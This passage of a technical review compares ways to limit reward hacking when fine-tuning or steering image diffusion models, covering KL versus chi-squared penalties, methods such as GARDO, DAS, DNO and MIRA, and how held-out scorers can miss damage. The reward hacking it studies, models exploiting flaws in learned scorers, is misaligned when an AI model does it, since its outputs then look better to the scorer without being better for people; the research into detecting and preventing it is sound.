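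In some of the other tests, where the distance was measured mattered more than which divergence was used. For a simulated insulin controller, penalising changes in individual decisions gave no improvement over the base controller with either divergence. Penalising changes in the situations those decisions led to reduced the losses by about a third with both.

Diffusion models have a similar problem. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) points out that the usual step-by-step penalty discourages changes to the intermediate steps even if the distribution of finished images stays the same. The paper adds a regularization term that acts on the generated images.

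### When unusual outputs are better

Chi-squared is also harsher than KL on good outputs that the base model rarely produces. With rewards between 0 and 1, a KL penalty of strength $\beta=0.1$ lets an output become up to about 22,000 times as likely as under the base model. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) combines KL with chi-squared, which lowers the limit to about $1+1/\beta$, or 11, ignoring constants.

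One of their examples, with numbers filled in, shows both sides of the argument. Suppose the base model gives an answer worth 0.5 half of the time. Two rare answers have a probability of 0.5% each, one worth 1 and the other worth 0. All the remaining answers are also worth 0. The reward model scores the common answers correctly, but its training data included neither rare answer, so it may swap their scores. The table gives the average true quality at a penalty strength of 0.1.

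| Penalty | Rare answers scored correctly | Rare answers swapped |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| KL and chi-squared | 0.50 | 0.47 |

When the scores are swapped, the KL penalty lets the worthless rare answer make up 60% of outputs, and average quality falls below the base model's 0.255. Strengthening the KL penalty can raise quality to about 0.42 at most, still below the combined penalty's 0.47. But when the scores are correct, the combined penalty loses most of the possible gain. At this strength, the KL penalty alone does better on average if the reward model scores the rare answers correctly more than about 47% of the time.

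The comparison therefore depends on how often unusual outputs with high scores are as good as their scores suggest, which neither divergence measures. Caution, the method of Yu and colleagues, is meant to assess this for each answer separately, while anchoring to preferred images uses those images as the standard instead of the base model.

He, Ye and colleagues (2025) apply the objection to image models in *GARDO*. Their method penalises only the images that the training reward ranks much higher than two other reward models do, about 10% of each training batch. It also resets the reference model as training proceeds and gives extra credit to good images that differ from others for the same prompt. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 2,000 steps with GenEval as the reward. The KL rows below use the same modified reward scaling, so they differ only in the penalty.

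| Training | GenEval | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No KL penalty | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.91 |
| KL penalty | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

The ordinary KL penalty preserved the HPSv3 score best but lost much of the GenEval gain. GARDO kept that gain and increased variety, though its HPSv3 score fell slightly below the base model's.

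A counting test by He and colleagues measured novelty more directly. They trained models on prompts for one to nine objects, then asked for ten, which the base model drew correctly only 1% of the time. Accuracy was 9% with a strong KL penalty, 27% with a weaker one, 28% with none and 38% with GARDO. The strong penalty clearly blocked a useful new ability. The weaker one barely affected that ability but lowered accuracy on one to nine objects from 77% to 56%.

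### Tests on image models

Other fine-tuning experiments give conflicting evidence on whether a KL penalty improves images or only slows training. *Flow-GRPO* (2025) provides the clearest evidence that it improves them. It trained the same image model on GenEval with and without a penalty, then measured general quality on separate prompts with DeQA, a learned score for image quality.

| Training | GenEval | DeQA | ImageReward | PickScore |
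|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.63 | 4.07 | 0.87 | 22.34 |
| No KL penalty | 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 | 21.16 |
| KL penalty | 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 | 22.37 |

The models trained with and without the penalty reached the same GenEval score, so weaker optimisation of that reward can't explain the difference in image quality. GenEval checks only what an image contains, so a model can score well with good or bad pictures. The penalty favours the solution closest to the base model, which keeps much of that model's image quality. With PickScore as the reward, removing the penalty did not lower measured quality, but different starting noises then produced nearly identical pictures.

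Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, found the opposite. Their penalised models gained reward more slowly, but showed qualitatively similar hacking once their rewards were comparable to those of unpenalised models. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' comparison to early stopping. The two image experiments used different training algorithms and perhaps different penalty strengths, so they don't directly refute each other.

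Several smaller tests favour the penalty. In *dFlowGRPO* (2026), a KL penalty significantly improved most other rewards when the model was trained on GenEval. In *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026), an adaptive penalty reduced the number of blank white backgrounds while keeping rewards high. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) trained on several rewards at once, and a moderate penalty reduced early reward hacking without lowering any final reward.

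Other papers found less benefit from a KL penalty. *Preserving Pretrained CFG Structure in RL for Diffusion Models* (2026) tested three KL strengths with four reward settings and found no consistent improvement from stronger penalties. With PickScore or HPSv2.1 as the reward, stronger penalties did not raise the target score and improved quality only unevenly. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) reports that a KL penalty lowered both reward and visual quality, and that a weak penalty failed to prevent reward hacking while a strong one restricted learning.

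The KL penalty's best results are mostly with narrow rewards such as GenEval, which leave much of the image unspecified. It helps less consistently with learned preference scores. *NormGuard* (2026) suggests one reason. Its method limits excess growth in the length of the vectors that the image model predicts, which improved a separate quality score at every KL strength tested. KL penalises the total amount of change, so it doesn't specifically suppress this harmful growth and may also restrict useful changes.

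Chi-squared has been tested less on images. *ROCM* (2025) compared KL with three other divergences in fast image models but did not include chi-squared.

### An experiment that could decide

The comparison of MIRA with DNO couldn't separate the effect of staying close to the base model from the effect of optimising less. A better test would steer one image model towards one learned reward in three ways: with a KL penalty, with a chi-squared penalty and with no penalty. Human judges would then compare images that had reached the same proxy reward.

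The prompts should include some that the base model usually handles well and some that it rarely does, such as requests for ten objects. If staying close protects quality, the penalised images should be better on both kinds of prompt. If it mainly blocks useful novelty, they should be better on the first kind and worse on the second. If the unpenalised images are just as good on both, the penalty does no more than early stopping.

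Researchers could also measure how often unusual outputs deserve their high scores. This is easiest with a language model, where people could rate answers that have equally high proxy rewards but very different probabilities under the base model. If the improbable answers are much worse, distance from the base model is a useful warning that the proxy reward is too high. If they are about as good, penalising distance discards good answers without making the rest more reliable.

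## Do the measurements show less reward hacking?

The most direct way to test whether a defence works is to have people compare images at equal proxy reward, but few studies have done this. Most papers use quicker measures, each of which can miss damage that another would detect.

| Measure | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out reward | Images that exploit errors specific to the steering reward | Errors that both reward models share |
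| CLIP score | Images that lose the requested subject | Distorted bodies, garish colours, repetition |
| Distance from base-model images | Any large change in the outputs | Whether the change was an improvement |
| Diversity score | Outputs that become alike | Poor quality, since varied failures also score well |
| Language model as judge | Obvious mismatches and unnatural images | Faults that its instructions or training lead it to overlook |
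| Human choice | What people like or dislike in the images they see | Lost variety, if people see only one image per method |

The steering reward can't be used to detect reward hacking, because it rises whether or not the images improve. *Sample Reward Soups* (2026) claims that its method for steering by several rewards at once avoids over-optimisation. But the paper mainly plots the rewards used for steering, for example the Aesthetic Score against PickScore. These plots are evidence of efficient optimisation, so the evidence that the method avoids over-optimisation is largely example images.

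### Scorers that make the same mistakes

A held-out reward is a good check only if its errors differ from those of the steering reward. Suppose two reward models each add normally distributed errors of the same typical size to true quality, and the correlation between their errors is $\rho$. If best-of-N selection with the first model changes average quality by $\Delta Q$ and that model's average error by $\Delta E$, the held-out score changes by

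$$\Delta Q+\rho\,\Delta E$$

Suppose quality falls by 0.5 and the steering reward's error grows by 2. If the errors are independent, the held-out score falls by 0.5, matching the fall in quality. If $\rho=0.5$, the held-out error grows by 1, so the held-out score rises by 0.5 even though quality fell.

The popular image scorers have a lot in common. The Aesthetic Score, PickScore and HPSv2 are all built on CLIP. HPSv3 is built on a newer vision-language model, but its training data extend HPSv2's. *HPSv3* also used an aesthetic predictor to choose which photographs to add, keeping the top 10% in each category, so the scorer may have inherited some of that predictor's biases.

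According to *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), PickScore mostly tracks visual appeal, while ImageReward puts more weight on whether the image matches the text.

The pattern of agreement between scorers fits their shared origins. *Can We Predict The Human Preference For Text-to-Image Content Prior To Generation* (2026) tested three networks that choose a promising starting noise, and counted how often the resulting image beat the ordinary one on several scorers. Of the images that improved on both HPSv2 and HPSv3, 78–80% also improved on PickScore, but only about half improved on ImageReward, which is roughly what chance would produce if the chosen noise had no effect on that score.

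Whether a method appears to work can therefore depend on which held-out reward is used. In *Direct Trajectory Optimization for Inference-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) steered SDXL with HPSv2 and compared the noise-optimisation method DNO with best-of-10. VQAScore is the probability that a question-answering model answers "yes" when asked whether the image shows what the prompt describes.

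| Method | HPSv2 (used for steering) | PickScore | ImageReward | VQAScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 28.19 | 22.58 | 0.874 | 82.60 |
| Best-of-10 | 30.90 | 23.10 | 1.155 | 84.33 |
| DNO | 38.23 | 24.02 | 1.145 | 83.77 |

Judged by PickScore alone, DNO looks clearly better than best-of-10. But despite its lead of more than seven points on HPSv2, it does no better on ImageReward or VQAScore. The scores alone can't show whether DNO's higher PickScore reflects a real improvement in appearance that ImageReward and VQAScore don't measure, or errors that PickScore shares with HPSv2.

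Nearly all the scorers miss certain faults. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) collected 202 pairs of images, each with one image that had visible artefacts and one that had none. They measured how often each scorer ranked the clean image higher, counting a tie as half.

| Scorer | Preferred the image without artefacts |
|---|---|
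| Aesthetic Score | 42% |
| DeQA | 51% |
| HPSv2 | 53% |
| UnifiedReward | 65% |
| ImageReward | 68% |

HPSv2 and DeQA did no better than chance, and the Aesthetic Score did worse. DeQA provided important evidence for KL penalties in the *Flow-GRPO* experiments. It may still respond to blur and noise, but a steady DeQA score doesn't rule out anatomical errors such as an extra arm.

Hong and colleagues also fine-tuned Janus-Pro, an image generator, with HPSv2 as the reward. The Aesthetic Score rose along with HPSv2 while measures of composition fell, so a researcher using the Aesthetic Score as the held-out reward would have missed the problem. Adding an object detector to the reward helped only partly, and the images remained oversaturated.

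Artefacts can be detected, though. Hong and colleagues optimised a general vision-language model's instructions for detecting them, and the model preferred the clean image in 80% of their pairs. A check like this would complement the usual held-out reward models, which apparently learned little about artefacts from ordinary preference data.

### Human judges and language-model judges

Human choice comes closest to true quality, but it is noisy. *HPSv3* reports average agreement of 59.9% among the people who labelled HPSv2's dataset and 76.5% among those who labelled its own. HPSv3's annotators had to judge at least 16 of 20 test pairs correctly to qualify. The professional artists who labelled those test pairs reached only 80% agreement.

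Disagreement among judges pulls win rates towards 50%. If a method produces the better image for 80% of prompts, and people recognise the better image 75% of the time, its measured win rate is only 65%. A modest win rate can therefore reflect a large difference in quality, especially when the judges are untrained.

People who compare single images also can't notice that a method always produces the same picture. Xie and colleagues measured variety separately by generating 50 images per prompt on FLUX and averaging the LPIPS distance between them. The average was 0.538 for the base model, 0.497 for HyperAlign, 0.466 for DanceGRPO and 0.390 for MixGRPO. This supports their claim that HyperAlign preserves more variety than the two fine-tuned models, although it loses some.

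Less variety can be an improvement, however. If a base model leaves out the requested dog in a fifth of its images, fixing that makes the images more alike. People need to see whole sets of images to judge whether the lost variety was worth having.

Language-model judges can agree closely with people when the difference between two methods is large. When Zhai and colleagues compared MIRA with DNO on Stable Diffusion v1.5, GPT-4o preferred MIRA in 80.0% of comparisons, and human volunteers preferred it in 80.3%. This agreement is good evidence that DNO's images were worse in that experiment. It is weaker evidence that GPT-4o is reliable when the methods are closer, as on SDXL, where people only slightly preferred MIRA to DNO.

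### Why results for DAS disagree

DAS, the sequential Monte Carlo method, is a baseline in several papers, and its results differ greatly between them. The table compares two of these papers, both of which use Stable Diffusion v1.5.

| Paper's own method | Steering reward for DAS | Prompts | Denoising steps | ImageReward, base model | ImageReward, DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperAlign | HPSv2 | Pick-a-Pic | 50 | 0.111 | −0.452 |
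| Null-TTA | PickScore | HPD | 100 | 0.339 | 0.871 |

The different rewards don't explain the contradiction. Kim and colleagues, who developed Null-TTA, also ran DAS with HPSv2 as the reward, and it raised HPSv2 from 0.279 to 0.306. In Xie and colleagues' experiment, DAS lowered the same reward from 0.250 to 0.239.

The prompts probably aren't the main reason either, because Xie and colleagues found a similar decline on GenEval's prompts, which are unrelated to the first set. DAS scored 0.34 there and the base model 0.39. Unsuitable settings are a more likely explanation.

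The number of denoising steps is one setting that could matter. At its default rate, DAS reaches only about half of the reward's full weight in 50 steps, so a 50-step run that kept that rate would steer more weakly, but this wouldn't push the scores below the base model's.

An unsuitable temperature could ruin the images. The strength of the push towards higher reward is inversely proportional to the temperature, and the original DAS experiments used a temperature a hundred times lower for PickScore than for the Aesthetic Score. A temperature that suits one reward could therefore push a hundred times too hard with another.

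DAS's computing time also differed, from 25 seconds per image in Xie and colleagues' comparison to 4 minutes 48 seconds in Kim and colleagues'. Xie and colleagues used half as many steps and faster hardware, which would explain some of the difference, and running fewer particles could explain more. Kim and colleagues kept the official settings and used 100 steps, as the developers of DAS did, so their result is probably the better guide to what DAS can do.

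Even the unsteered scores vary between papers. Kim and colleagues report an ImageReward of 0.339 for Stable Diffusion v1.5 on HPD prompts, whereas Zhang and colleagues report 0.015 for the same model on HPD test prompts. This gap of 0.32 is more than half the gain Kim and colleagues report from DAS. Different prompt subsets or sampling settings could explain the gap. Comparing raw scores across papers is therefore unreliable, and it is better to compare each method's gain over the base model in the same experiment.

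The equal-time tests of MIRA against DAS disagree in a different way, because the ranking changed with the reward. MIRA's 37.8% win rate on the Aesthetic Score matches 17 wins on the 45 animal prompts, and two equally good methods would produce a split at least that uneven about 14% of the time. Its 77.8% win rate on darkness matches 35 wins, a split that two equally good methods would almost never produce.

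The results probably reverse because a higher Aesthetic Score often goes with a better picture, at least at first, while a black rectangle gets the highest darkness reward. A stronger optimiser would therefore do better on Aesthetic Score but worse on darkness. MIRA may succeed on darkness because it optimises less. If so, its success isn't evidence that it would produce better images at the same reward.

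### Equal reward and equal computation

A method that barely changes the base model's images will hardly ever hack the reward. To tell whether a method steers better or only steers less, researchers need to compare methods at the same proxy reward, or run each one at many strengths and compare the whole curves. In the experiments in *ROCM*, weakening the regularisation first improved actual preference and then reduced it. If one method is run near its peak and another well past it, the first will look better in a single comparison even if the second has the higher peak.

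Kim and colleagues come closest to this standard. They ran Null-TTA at nine strengths and plotted the steering reward against held-out rewards, but their main plots show each competitor at only one strength. They also varied the number of particles in DAS and the number of optimisation steps in DNO, and Null-TTA still had the better trade-off. More steps strengthen DNO's optimisation, but more particles mostly make DAS's sampling more accurate. The temperature controls how strongly DAS optimises the reward, so this comparison may have missed the best version of DAS.

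A fair comparison also gives each method the same amount of computation. In Xie and colleagues' table for Stable Diffusion v1.5, the base model and the fastest version of HyperAlign take 3 seconds per image, while a search over noise candidates takes 250 seconds. In that time, the base model could generate about 83 images for best-of-N to choose from. Best-of-N is therefore an essential baseline for slow methods, but Xie and colleagues included it only in their FLUX comparison.

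HyperAlign's speed during generation also depends on earlier training, which takes 8 GPU-hours for Stable Diffusion v1.5. DyMO, a gradient-based method, could generate about 178 images in that time. Training HyperAlign would therefore save a great deal of time for a service that produces millions of images, but none for someone who wants only a few.

Comparing methods at equal reward shows how long each takes to reach it. In Kim and colleagues' tests, Null-TTA reached an HPSv2 score of 0.375 in 8 minutes 40 seconds, while DNO took 19 minutes 38 seconds. Methods can also be compared by the reward they reach in a given time. With less than five minutes per image, Null-TTA scored 0.347 and DAS 0.306. That second comparison can't establish which method hacks less, because Null-TTA optimised further.

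Some papers count runs of the image model instead of seconds. *NoiseTilt* (Hwang, Min and colleagues, 2026) reports that its sampler needed 25 runs to exceed the Aesthetic Score that the best competing method reached with 500. This is a large advantage, but methods that use the same number of runs can differ in time and memory, since a run takes more of both when its gradient is also needed.

### Old base models exaggerate the benefits

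Much of the evidence for DAS, Null-TTA and MIRA comes from Stable Diffusion v1.5, a 2022 model that makes frequent mistakes. A method can therefore optimise a flawed reward quite heavily and still correct more errors than it introduces.

Zhang and colleagues' results suggest how much this matters. Their method, DTO, directly optimises the noise predictions along the sampling path, then pulls them partway back towards the base model's. The table gives DTO's lead over best-of-10 on HPD prompts when HPSv2 is the steering reward.

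| Base model | Lead on HPSv2 | Lead on ImageReward |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.5 | 13.27 | 0.137 |
| SDXL | 12.11 | 0.065 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 11.71 | 0.020 |

On the newest of the three models, DTO still gained almost 12 more points of proxy reward than best-of-10, but its lead on the held-out reward nearly disappeared. That model may have few faults left that this kind of steering can fix, or ImageReward may be too old to distinguish good images from excellent ones. HPSv2 has a similar limitation, since according to *HPSv3* its training data include no images from models newer than Stable Diffusion 2.0. Either way, a large held-out gain on Stable Diffusion v1.5 is weak evidence of a similar gain on current models.

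### What verifiable answers add

Language-model experiments can avoid some of these problems by using questions with checkable answers. An answer to a maths problem is right or wrong whatever score it receives, so researchers can measure true quality without another learned scorer. Checking also takes little enough compute that they can do it for thousands of candidates per question. In the tests of caution on GSM8K, for example, accuracy under plain best-of-N fell well below its peak as the number of candidates grew, which is clearer evidence of over-optimisation than any held-out image score provides.

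A correct final answer can still follow from faulty reasoning or come with a confusing explanation, and a program that passes every test can fail on an input the tests don't cover. Automatic checking can also penalise a correct solution for leaving out a required final line, so some of the measured decline may be due to formatting. Accuracy also doesn't measure how varied the responses are.

Tasks with reliable checks least need a reward model, because a developer can often use the check itself to choose an answer. Reward models matter most for essays, advice and pictures, where people disagree and no such check exists. Good results on maths are therefore stronger evidence about how over-optimisation works than about which defence will protect open-ended writing.

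GenEval is the nearest equivalent for images, and it has the same weakness. In the *Flow-GRPO* experiments, the model trained without a KL penalty scored high on GenEval but produced poor-quality images.

### A test that could settle the ranking

No independent benchmark appears to compare these defences under common conditions. Nearly all published comparisons come from the developers of one of the methods, who choose the prompts and the settings for the competing methods. Even careful researchers usually know their own method's settings best.

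A convincing test would need a team with no method of its own to run best-of-N, DAS, DNO, Null-TTA, MIRA and HyperAlign on the same hardware, with the same prompts and reward model versions. The developers of each method could recommend settings in advance, and the team would use an equal amount of computation to tune each method on prompts kept out of the comparison. Using Stable Diffusion v1.5 would allow comparison with earlier papers, but the team should also test at least one current image model.

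Each method should run at several strengths, from barely noticeable steering to obvious over-optimisation. People would compare images from different methods at equal proxy reward to find which method does the least damage for a given gain. They would also compare the methods at their best settings within a fixed time per image, which is the comparison that matters to someone choosing a method. Separate judges would check sets of images for variety and individual images for artefacts.

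The whole test should use at least two steering rewards, one built on CLIP and one not. If the defences rank differently under different rewards, as MIRA and DAS did, no single ranking of them would be meaningful.

The test would also need many more judgements than most existing studies have. About 20 independent comparisons give an 80% chance of detecting an 80% win rate at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a 55% win rate with the same reliability takes about 780, and differences that small are likely once every method has been tuned properly.
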